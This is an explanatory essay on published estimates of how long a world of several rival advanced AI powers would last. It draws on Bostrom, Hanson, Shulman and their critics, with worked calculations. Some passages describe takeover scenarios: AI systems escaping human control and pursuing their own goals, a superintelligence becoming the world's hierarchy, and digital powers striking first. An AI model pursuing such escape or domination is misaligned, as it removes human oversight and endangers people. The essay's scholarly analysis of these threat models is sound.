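# How long would a world of several rival advanced AI powers last? The published estimates

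## What counts as a multipolar AI world, and when does it end?

A multipolar AI world is one in which several powers hold advanced artificial intelligence and none of them can impose its will on all the others. The powers may be states, companies or AI systems acting for themselves, and two are enough. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have written a good deal about whether such a world would come about, and whether humans would fare better in it than under one dominant power, but much less about how long it would last. Few give a figure, and those who do choose different start and end events, so two authors who give the same number of years may be describing different periods.

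### One power or several

The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop would qualify. A world whose advanced cultures had all come to hold the same values would also qualify. A singleton can be diverse internally. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many people with their own goals.

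A decisive strategic advantage would let one power rule over its rivals. Bostrom uses the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A power with a single unguarded weakness would fail this test, however far ahead it was elsewhere. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the time and the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have given its owner the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A leader who hesitates may therefore lose the decisive advantage, and one who never uses it leaves the rivals in place. A power might gain the advantage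 years before using it, so an author could reasonably date the end of the multipolar period to either event.

In the strict sense, a world is multipolar unless one actor could behave with impunity even if the rest of the world united against it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the term this way and holds that human civilisation has always been multipolar, even during America's "unipolar moment" after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations remained strong enough to check the US government. Multipolarity in this sense has no beginning that anyone could usefully date, so the duration of a multipolar *AI* world has to be measured from some event in the history of AI.

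Looser usage is common. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts a future as "unipolar" if AI laboratories work closely with a government or pass into its ownership, or if a single artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches capable humans at most mental work) escapes control. Yet if the United States nationalised its laboratories, China would still have its army and its own AI, so the multipolar world would not have ended on Bales's test. Usage is also loose about how many powers make a world multipolar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "Multipolar Strategy" for a plan of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment modelled on the Cold War, which scholars of international relations usually call bipolar.

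The most common short definition raises a further difficulty because it doesn't allow a multipolar world to have a duration. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on a website for AI safety research, describes a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Read literally, this describes a final outcome, so if somebody takes over after forty years, the scenario was never multipolar. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* avoids the problem by allowing that a singleton may emerge later from a multipolar scenario, through shifts in power among the developers or the machines. Under this definition, a multipolar world is a period that may end, so it can have a duration.

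### Where the clock starts

Much depends on takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it. *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Bostrom's model, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given effort). If the AI supplies more and more of the effort while the difficulty stays level or drops, its intelligence rises faster. Grace does not find Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff convincing, but his terms are still used. They describe how long machine intelligence takes to rise, not how long rivals coexist, though the two are easy to confuse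 in a passage that refers only to "the transition".

The earliest sensible start is when several parties have human-level AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, the instalment of Grace's guide that covers multipolar scenarios, said that such scenarios can arise well before anyone can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The commenter was thinking of the economist Robin Hanson's world of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. This starting point suits writers mainly interested in economies and states.

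Other authors start the multipolar period only once several parties hold superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, ask whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future, and reserve "multipolar" for the case of many. This start is later than the earlier one by roughly the time the second power needs to get from human level to superintelligence. The choice of start hardly affects the total length in a fast takeoff, where the difference is a matter of days, but it could change the total by decades in a slow one.

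A multipolar period can also be dated from when several AI systems are no longer under human control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an AGI "released" once it pursues its goals autonomously, whether by its designers' intent, by accident, or through its own efforts. Some systems might become superintelligent before their release and others after it. Release changes the rivals from governments and firms that use AI to the AIs themselves. An author who treats these two stages as one period will arrive at a longer duration than one who thinks release begins a new contest.

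Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use "takeoff" in a narrower sense than Bostrom. For them, it begins when an AGI is created and ends when the system has been released and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may happen before the system becomes superintelligent. So "after takeoff" can refer to a different date in their work than in Bostrom's.

### Where it stops

A multipolar AI world may end with one power winning, by force or by outgrowing the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others, which would leave little time for rivalry. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy",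 while a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarchy".

The powers may instead merge or bind themselves by treaty, in which case the date the multipolar world ends depends heavily on the terms. Under Bostrom's two-ability test, a treaty body that could stop any challenge to its authority and settle who holds which territory would be a singleton, but an arms agreement that any signatory could leave would not. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* lists international treaties among the things that could stop AI systems from gaining a decisive advantage, and so keep the world multipolar. So the same treaty could count as the end of a multipolar world for one author and a reason it lasts for another. Some of Bostrom's routes to a singleton would be hard to date because they are gradual, such as values converging over generations or a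 self-enforcing moral code spreading from one group to the next. Bostrom also would not count a merger on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies remained within reach.

A third possibility is that a new kind of mind or economy replaces all the old rivals, much as Hanson expects his em era to give way to something else. The successors may be as divided as the powers they displaced, so such a replacement is not evidence of consolidation into one power.

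Finally, humans may lose out while the rivals survive. *Superintelligence 17* summarises how Bostrom thinks this could happen without a war. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live, and all income goes to capital, which includes the AIs. People who own capital become very rich, and the others depend on charity or redistribution. Violence could bring a similar result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity on balance, partly because humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, but they warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long and indecisive conflict among AIs. The world would still be multipolar, but an author concerned with human prospects may treat this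 as the end because people no longer take part in what follows.

### One story, three durations

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. Two states reach human-level AI in 2030 and become rivals. In 2032, humans lose control of the systems that run both states' industries and armed forces. In 2033, the two sets of systems merge into a single agency that nobody can challenge.

| Start | End | Duration |
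|---|---|---|
| Rivals appear (2030) | Rivals merge (2033) | Three years |
| Rivals appear (2030) | Humans lose control (2032) | Two years |
| AI systems slip human control (2032) | Rivals merge (2033) | One year |

Three authors could agree on every event and date in this example and still publish figures that differ by a factor of three. If the 2033 merger were only an agreement that either side could break, a fourth answer would be that the multipolar world had lasted three years so far and had not ended.

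### Calendar time and subjective time

Durations also differ in their unit. Calendar time is time by the clock. Subjective time is time as lived by a mind that may run faster or slower than a human brain, and the conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = calendar time × speed-up

If the minds in the example think fifty times as fast as humans, the three calendar years from 2030 to 2033 amount to 150 subjective years. At the same speed-up, a subjective century takes two calendar years. If the speed changes along the way, the total is the sum of the subjective years in each stretch. For example, a speed-up of 10 for the first two years and 100 for the third gives 20 + 100 = 120 subjective years, five-sixths of them in the last calendar year. Rivals that run at different speeds would experience different amounts of time over the same period, and humans would still experience three years.

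Whether calendar years or subjective years matter more depends on what has to happen before the period can end. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of Grace's guide, describes a "speed superintelligence" that does what a human does, only faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. Such minds could fit generations' worth of bargaining and plotting into a calendar year, but they could not build factories at the same pace. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. If he is right, 150 subjective years of rivalry would contain 150 years of thinking but far less than 150 years of ordinary history. A subjective figure can be compared with calendar figures only if it comes with a stated speed-up.

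### Stated durations, implied durations and silence

A stated duration is a length of time an author gives outright. It is the best evidence of what the author believes, provided its start, end and unit are clear.

An implied duration is calculated from an author's story, by subtracting dates or adding up the lengths of stages. It needs more caution because the author may have picked the dates to make the scenario vivid and may hold no view about the interval between them. Rounding also matters when the interval is short. Rivals who appear "in 2030" and merge "in 2033" may have coexisted for barely more than two years or for almost four. If the story ends while the rivals are still at odds, it gives only a minimum duration.

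Most sources don't say how long a multipolar AI world would last, though they often use words that sound like a duration. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a fairly stable equilibrium of several AIs that lasts "well into the singularity", but doesn't specify how long that is. The participant who raised Hanson's ems under *Superintelligence 17* added that their world might not stay multipolar "for very long", but did not elaborate. In his 2005 note, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would "eventually" form a singleton, but gave no date. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, but he says he is not arguing for this, and he grants in a footnote that his assumptions might hold "for only a short period".

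Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the chance that more than one AI survives the opening contest. They base this on the time one AI needs to prepare an attack, the time another needs to prepare a defence, and the time by which the defender lags behind the attacker. Their model does not include how long the survivors then go on sharing the world.

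## How long would Hanson's age of em last, and where does the figure come from?

Robin Hanson (2016) suggests in *The Age of Em* that his world of ems, or brain emulations, would last "a year or two". In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he specifies that this is calendar time and that typical ems might experience millennia during it.

Making an em would require cheap, fast parallel computers, scanners that record which brain cells connect to which, and models of how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that all three could be good enough within about a century. The em would think and behave much like the person whose brain was scanned, but would be as easy to copy as any other computer file.

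Copying ems affects how long the age lasts because it lets the economy grow faster. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines add little without extra workers. With ems, factories could make workers just as quickly. Hanson concludes that world output, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month. Competition among ems would push most wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, and humans would retire and live on their investments.

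The typical em in the book is a "kilo-em", which runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, an em experiences one or two thousand years in one or two calendar years, so the two versions of Hanson's figure agree.

### Ten doublings in ten months

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculates how long ems would have before ordinary AI caught up with them. Ordinary AI means software that people write or train rather than copy from a brain. Once it reaches human level, employers no longer have a special need for ems.

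The calculation starts from an informal survey. In his talk, Hanson describes asking AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At 10 per cent every twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 years, and at 5 per cent it takes 400. Hanson uses three centuries in the post, and supposes that ems arrive when ordinary AI has covered half the remaining distance:

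- 300 years ÷ 15 years per doubling = 20 doublings of the economy
- 20 doublings ÷ 2 = 10 doublings left when ems arrive
- 10 doublings × 1 month per doubling = 10 months

To convert years to doublings, Hanson assumes that economies grow mainly by innovating, so each doubling of output brings roughly the same amount of progress across all fields, including AI. If AI research keeps its place relative to other fields, an economy that grows 180 times as fast will make 150 years' worth of AI progress in ten months.

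World output would rise 1,024-fold in those ten months. Hanson argues that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, which would make the era at least ten centuries long for them. He thinks the era is worth studying because that leaves plenty of time for cultural and social change.

He then varies the assumptions behind the estimate of ten economic doublings. Ems might speed up AI research in particular, because researchers could inspect emulated brain circuits and experiment with them. Hanson doubts that this would even double the relative pace of AI research, since programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled code, but if it did, the estimate would fall to five. Much of the em economy's growth could also come from making more ems, which raises output without innovation. If half of the growth came this way, the economy would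 double twice for each step of innovation, and the estimate would rise to twenty.

| Case | Doublings left | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main case | 10 | 10 months |
| AI research advances twice as fast relative to other fields | 5 | 5 months |
| Half of growth comes from making more ems | 20 | 20 months |
| Both changes together | 10 | 10 months |
| Ordinary AI needs 200 years, not 300 | 6.7 | about 7 months |
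| Ordinary AI needs 400 years, not 300 | 13.3 | about 13 months |

The last three rows apply Hanson's method to cases he did not work out. In the book, he expects ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. That would leave more than ten doublings and bring the result closer to his "year or two".

### Would other AI follow within hours?

Hanson wrote the post to answer critics who expect ordinary AI only a few hours after the first ems, too soon for an age of em to be worth studying. They argue that about a thousand researchers of average quality work on AI today, and that an em economy could replace them with a million ems, each a hundred times as good and a million times as fast. Multiplied together, these three gains would make progress a hundred billion times as fast, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

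Hanson replies that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Overcoming Bias reports that where people have measured this, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make about twice as much progress. Also, most useful innovation happens outside formal research. If progress were proportional to research spending, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster than others, but Hanson sees little sign of this.

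But square-root returns alone would still leave the age of em very short. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that multiple of today's pace, the 150 years of work left when ems arrive would take just over four hours, which is about what the critics claimed.

The cost of running ems is a better defence of Hanson's figure. Running an em a million times as fast as a human costs at least a million times as much, so a million such ems would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on AI research, and the time it took to grow would count as part of the em era. A smaller effort gives a result close to Hanson's. With square-root returns, finishing in ten months takes about 32,000 times today's research effort, or some 32 million human-speed ems if a thousand people do the work now. Ten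 times as many ems would cut the period to about three months.

Hanson also points out that fast, cheap researchers would speed up other fields. If most innovation accelerated along with AI research, the economy would grow faster too, and the number of doublings before ordinary AI caught up would hardly change. How far AI research could pull ahead depends on how much innovation has to wait for physical processes. Much AI research can be done in software, so it might advance much faster than fields that have to build and test things. A tenfold relative advantage would shorten Hanson's ten months to one month. Shortening the period to a few hours would take an advantage of more than a thousandfold, whereas Hanson allows less than twofold.

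### AI has advanced without ems

The three-century figure now looks like the weakest number in the calculation. When Hanson wrote the post, recent AI demonstrations did not sway him because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive for their time. In 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He also grew more confident about ems. In the book he had put the unconditional chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future at 5 per cent or more, and he raised it to 80 per cent in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias. Even after the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared, he thought emulations "a bit more likely" than large language models to reach human level first, in *When will computers be smarter than humans*.

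Ordinary AI has since improved quickly without brain emulation. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". This reversal is hard to reconcile with a field that moves 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level AI every twenty years, although one expert's change of mind does not measure the distance that remains. A reader of *Researcher Returns Diminish* commented that the post had "aged badly".

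Under Hanson's own method, the length of the age of em depends heavily on how long ordinary AI would take to reach human level. If it needs another thirty years at today's rate of growth, that is two economic doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, one doubling is left, which the em economy would complete in a month. The age of em would then last a month, or about 83 subjective years for a kilo-em. If ordinary AI reaches human level before ems arrive, the age of em as he describes it never starts.

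By 2023 Hanson was giving a version of the figure that doesn't depend on ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes him as expecting AI, perhaps as emulations and "perhaps also in more alien forms", to dominate an economy that doubles every few months or faster. He thought another transition to even faster growth might plausibly follow "within a year or two". This version relies on the history of economic growth rather than on an estimate of how far ordinary AI lags behind ems.

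### What three past eras can support

Hanson had been working on that history since the 1990s. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output over two million years as a series of "modes", each with its own steady doubling time. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls this work the main attempt known to its author to explore whether another, faster mode could follow. In the version Hanson prefers, revised in 2000, there are three modes:

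| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The industrial date is so late because industry gradually displaces the older economy in the model. Industry has been adding to output for much longer, but by 2020 its contribution has only just overtaken the rest. This gradual change also explains why the observed doubling time is still about 15 years, not 6.3.

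Each growth mode doubled more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next speeds up by a similar factor, it will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At that rate, the 7.6 to 9.2 doublings in the table would take about 10 to 21 weeks, well short of a year. At one doubling a month, "a year or two" means 12 to 24 doublings, more than in any human era so far. The closest precedent is the growth of animal brains before humans. Hanson lists this as an earlier mode with about 16 doublings, but cautions that brain size and economic output are not directly comparable.

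The book draws on a wider set of historical patterns. Hanson notes that each era had larger social groups and faster growth than the one before, but a similar total number of humans. From this he "roughly" infers that the age of em would last a year or two. So the figure has two sources, the historical pattern and the count of doublings until ordinary AI catches up. Their agreement supports the figure less than it appears to, because both assume that output doubles about once a month.

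Counting doublings does badly when tested on the industrial era. In the growth paper, Hanson calculates that if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but no new mode began in either year. Using the 16 doublings of brain growth moves the date to 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

The estimate also depends on the choice of model. A plain sum of four exponential terms fits the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. Eight doublings would then take between five months and 32 years. Hanson also considers a slow case in which output doubles every two years for twenty doublings, so the era lasts forty years.

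Other researchers question whether history divides into modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single accelerating curve, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions are gentle undulations. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, its basic equation is

rate of change of output = s × output^(1+B)

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the last. If the first doubling of the em economy took a month and the rest followed this rule, ten doublings would take about three months. The same equation eventually sends output to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman does not take that literally, but reads it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than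 it looks.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds very little evidence for a long accelerating trend of this kind. A one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. That is a problem for Hanson's projection too, because a single jump is not a series that can be extended to predict the next era or its length.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to projecting from past eras at all. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To judge whether the bomb would wipe out humanity, you would work out what the explosion would do, and the usual pace of economic transitions would be irrelevant. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating the rates. He has a point, since a rough pattern is better than nothing when no one has a reliable model. But the pattern is very rough. In the December 2000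 abstract of his growth paper, Hanson (2000) writes only that it "weakly suggests" a new mode, and in *A Post-Em-Era Hint* he calls his inferences about the em era crude speculations from three data points.

### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson bases his monthly doubling on how fast machines can copy themselves, as well as on the historical speed-up. In a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 review on Econlib, he says that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Past speed-ups between eras suggest a doubling time of a week to a month, and Hanson settles on a month.

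Caplan finds these arguments "astoundingly weak". He argues that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and shortages of good locations would all slow growth, and that humans would have to do any crucial job that ems did badly, at human speed. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled today's growth rate. In a follow-up post on Econlib, he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan's obstacles are mostly political and practical, and Yudkowsky's question about physical limits does not address those.

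If Caplan is right about growth, the age of em would last 75 years instead of ten months. At twice today's growth rate, the economy would double about every 7.5 years, and Hanson's figure assumes ten doublings.

### Can the figure serve as a multipolar duration?

In all of these calculations, the em era ends when ordinary AI reaches human level or some innovation starts a faster mode of growth, not because one power has won. *A Post-Em-Era Hint* (Overcoming Bias) suggests two candidates for that innovation, a better language for expressing brain states and something like prediction markets that would let ems combine their beliefs on many topics. Hanson models the change on the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, neither of which left the world under one government.

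Hanson's em world is politically divided. Most ems live in a few large city-states. The copies of one original human form a "clan", and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Members of a clan act together in finance, law and politics, and shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the government of firms and cities. Hanson expects fewer small wars than today but more big ones. Strong central rulers would be more feasible, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of itself in positions of trust. A worldwide authority could in principle restrict the copying of ems, but it would need intensive surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

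Hanson's method assumes much of this division. He reasons from supply and demand, with many competitors and little regulation, and in his talk he says that economists who do so are looking at "a world where no one's in charge". His "year or two" is therefore an estimate of how long an economic era would last, assuming no single power controls it. He does not estimate how long the cities and clans would keep one another in check.

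The em world might come under one ruler before the era ended. A big war could leave one city supreme, a coalition of clans could take over the rest, or one city could outgrow the others. Fast minds make this more likely in any given calendar year, because more generations pass. In his review on Econlib, Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent, because about a hundred generations would pass. By the same arithmetic, if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of falling permanently under one ruler, the chance of this happening would be about 40 per cent in one year and 64 per cent in two. No one has shown that 0.5 per cent is the right number, but a political order that would seem very secure by human standards could easily fail within Hanson's year or two.

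The division could also outlast the era if rival cities all adopted the next kind of mind at about the same time. Or one city might adopt it first and pull ahead, which Bostrom discusses as a second transition. Hanson says he cannot tell what happens after the age of em. His figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long a multipolar world would last.

Hanson also excludes from the em era the transition between today's economy and one that doubles every month, because people in the middle of such a change are harder to predict. He expects this transition to take roughly ten years or less. Several states or firms could already hold powerful AI during those years, so counting from the start of the transition, his scenario could include up to eleven or twelve years of rivalry before the next era began.

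## Why did Bostrom expect a multipolar outcome to be short-lived?

Bostrom borrows much of Hanson's economics for his picture of a world with several machine powers, but he thinks such a world could soon come under one authority. He opens chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 159) by warning that the competitive society he is about to describe is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting".

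Bostrom never says how many years a multipolar outcome would last, and the chapter's few phrases about time suggest different lengths. On page 169 he calls the era of human-like emulations "a very brief interlude in sidereal time", by which he means calendar time. On page 184 he writes that a treaty might produce a singleton "almost immediately", but that rivals who fail to agree might enter an "interminable conflict" and never form one. The chapter's main example concerns a lead of a few days. It doesn't give a figure of "decades or centuries" before a single power emerged, though one reader took the book to allow that long.

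Bostrom counts from a late point, when several competing agencies are already superintelligent. He gives no probability that the rivals would unify, but describes three ways they might: a further technological leap, a change in how large an organisation can grow, and a treaty. Grace writes in *Superintelligence 17* that the small space Bostrom gives to multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the opposite view.

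### A lead of three days

A second transition is a technological leap after the arrival of machine intelligence, large and sudden enough to give one of the surviving powers a decisive strategic advantage. A breakthrough in nanotechnology or weapons could start one. If the first superintelligences are emulations, they might also start one by inventing AI that improves itself. Bostrom expects millions, billions or even trillions of copies of the best research minds to be working on better machine intelligence, some at many times human speed, so he thinks the emulation era would be brief. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, likewise calls emulation "not a stable resting point". Hanson's "year or two" is similarly short.

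On page 177, Bostrom imagines two projects that enter the first transition a few days apart. AI improves slowly enough that the leader never gets far enough ahead to take over, and both projects become superintelligent powers. The leader is still a few days ahead, but research now runs perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than humans could do it. The next major technology might take days, hours or minutes to develop, and the leader would have it first.

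The same few days now hold far more research. If the lead is three days and research runs a thousand times as fast as today,

3 days × 1,000 = 3,000 days, or about 8.2 years of research at the human pace.

An AI working a million times faster than humans would do about 8,200 years of human research in three days. A follower three days behind would therefore be thousands of years behind in knowledge, even if the gap in calendar time had not grown.

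Bostrom then adds a qualification that removes much of the force of the example. If technology also spreads faster, through espionage or other channels, and does so by the same factor as research, the effect disappears. Suppose a secret takes a year to leak when humans are doing both the research and the spying:

| Research and leaks speed up by | Three-day lead, in research time | Time for a secret to leak | Lead once leaks are counted, in research time |
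|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human pace) | 3 days | 1 year | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8.2 years | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 8,200 years | 32 seconds | 1 year |

If leaks sped up as much as research, the leader would never be more than one research-year ahead, however fast the machines think. That is also the largest lead a human laboratory could have if its secrets leaked after a year. Bostrom doesn't estimate how fast secrets would spread. Leaks might speed up even more than research, because the follower is a superintelligence too and a file takes no longer to steal if a century of work went into it. But the leader would also be better at guarding its files. Things a rival cannot copy as a file, such as a working factory, would spread much more slowly.

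If leaks do keep up, Bostrom says, the steepness of the second leap relative to the general pace of events at the time still matters. With the same thousandfold speed-up and three-day lead but no leaks, a leap made of many small gains spread over 80 years' worth of research takes 29 days, and the leader is ahead by about a tenth of the total gain at any moment. If the whole gain arrives within one research-year, the leader has all of it in under nine hours, and for more than two and a half days the follower has none. Only the second case looks like a chance to take over. Bostrom also notes that the faster everything moves after the first transition, the less steep the second will tend to be. This counts against his example, which assumes very fast research.

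Another reason to expect a slower second transition is that the first might be sped up by a "hardware overhang", meaning that enough computers to run a great many machine minds already exist when someone writes the software. In an endnote on page 289, Bostrom concedes that the second transition wouldn't have this overhang, though he thinks a dramatic software breakthrough could have a similar effect. He also explains in the chapter that copies of digital minds would soon use up all the available hardware. The inventors of a better mind would then have to remove existing digital workers from their machines, or build more machines, before they could run it in large numbers.

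The example is also weaker for anything that has to be built, since factories would not speed up as much as thought. A three-day lead might be enough if the decisive technology is software, but if it is a weapon that takes a month to produce, the follower can start production three days after the leader and may have its own weapon before the leader can use its stock.

One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that a second transition might stall for lack of money, because population growth and continual redistribution would leave no individual with capital to spare for difficult AI research. That might be true of individuals living at subsistence level, but a state could still raise taxes to pay for the research. Bostrom expects that without redistribution, the clans that save most will own a growing share of the economy. Those clans could easily afford the research.

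### Would the leader strike?

Bostrom thinks a power with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it in a second transition than in the first. Its leaders would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so they would understand what their lead allowed them to do. They might also have less to fear from retaliation. A digital population that lost nine-tenths of its members in a counterattack could restore them from backups, and minds with no natural lifespan might accept years of rebuilding in return for a larger share of the universe.

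Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives an example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the inhabitants care about their own survival, they have strong reason to oppose an attack that gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of dying. If they care only about a common cause, the loss is no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement of copies, and they can restore their numbers on hardware built with the spoils.

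The example shows why deterrence might fail between digital powers, but it assumes that the first strike works. Backups protect defenders as well as attackers. If a population can survive the loss of nine-tenths of its members, an enemy has to find and destroy almost every copy to eliminate it, and a single hidden store could be enough to start again. Easy copying may therefore make wars more frequent but not more decisive. Shulman's attacker would still win if it could seize all the territory and industry, because a stored mind can't fight without hardware. But seizing them takes longer than launching missiles, and the three-day lead might run out first.

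### Organisations without disloyal members

Bostrom argues that digital minds might remove part of what limits the size of firms and states. In a large organisation, many members put their own interests first. They compete for position, hide mistakes and do less than they could, so the organisation has to pay for supervision and incentives. These agency problems, as economists call them, offset the advantages of size. With fewer of them, firms and states might grow much larger, and one might eventually include everyone.

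Bostrom takes the idea of a superorganism from Shulman, who defines it as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for a short job, delete the copy and begin the next job with a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the most successful. Self-interested emulations would resist being deleted, so they could not work this way.

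The same methods would produce loyalty. The group would test a saved mind in staged situations, make as many copies as it needed, and replace each copy before experience could change its values. In a market where copying had pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would have to allow them too or risk defeat.

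Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Bostrom also widens it, writing that a superorganism's members must all be committed to one goal but need not be copies of the same mind (p. 179). Copying alone doesn't ensure a shared goal, because a copy of a selfish man will care about itself and not about the original man. To build a superorganism, someone must already be able to give many minds the same final goal, which is a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI.

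Bostrom recognises that the advantage may be modest. It is greatest where the law forbids employers to delete emulations against their will, since ordinary firms would then have to support obsolete workers indefinitely. Where such deletion is legal, every employer gets much of the same flexibility. A group descended from one person would also have a narrow range of talents, even if it gained diverse skills by training one copy in accounting and another in electrical engineering.

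Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, is more sceptical. He notes that successful species and organisations share values closely on a small scale, as in a single brain or a team, but much less on the scale of a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart, and detecting and correcting this could take a lot of resources. Short-lived copies of one mind would avoid drift but innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies have learned in different jobs. The best all-round em could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that most of the gains require shared values. An em could agree before its creation to end its life when it can no longer pay for its computing, and ordinary contracts and property rights would then be enough to secure those gains.

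*From AGI to ASI* (2026) has arguments for both sides. Collectives of AI agents could be copies of one base agent and exchange information at very high bandwidth, which would help them coordinate. But human groups get part of their collective intelligence from the diversity that comes with specialisation, and uniform groups can't gain the same benefit. If AI also works better when specialised, the specialised agents would need to coordinate. Whole automated companies might then come to act as single large agents, though there could still be many such companies.

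Hanson's most damaging objection is that even if sharing values gives organisations an advantage, this shows only that they would become somewhat larger than they are now. In Shulman's competitive argument, superorganisms come to make up most of the population, but a dozen of them could still rule a dozen countries. Shulman's answer is that conquest or an agreement between them, rather than superior productivity, would reduce the dozen to one.

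Superorganisms could even make a divided world last longer. Shulman describes how a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of a tested mind, perhaps one for every other resident. Bostrom quotes this passage and concludes that this would first consolidate power. It would do so within each country, but a government that no longer has to fear a coup or a revolution is also a more durable rival to other governments.

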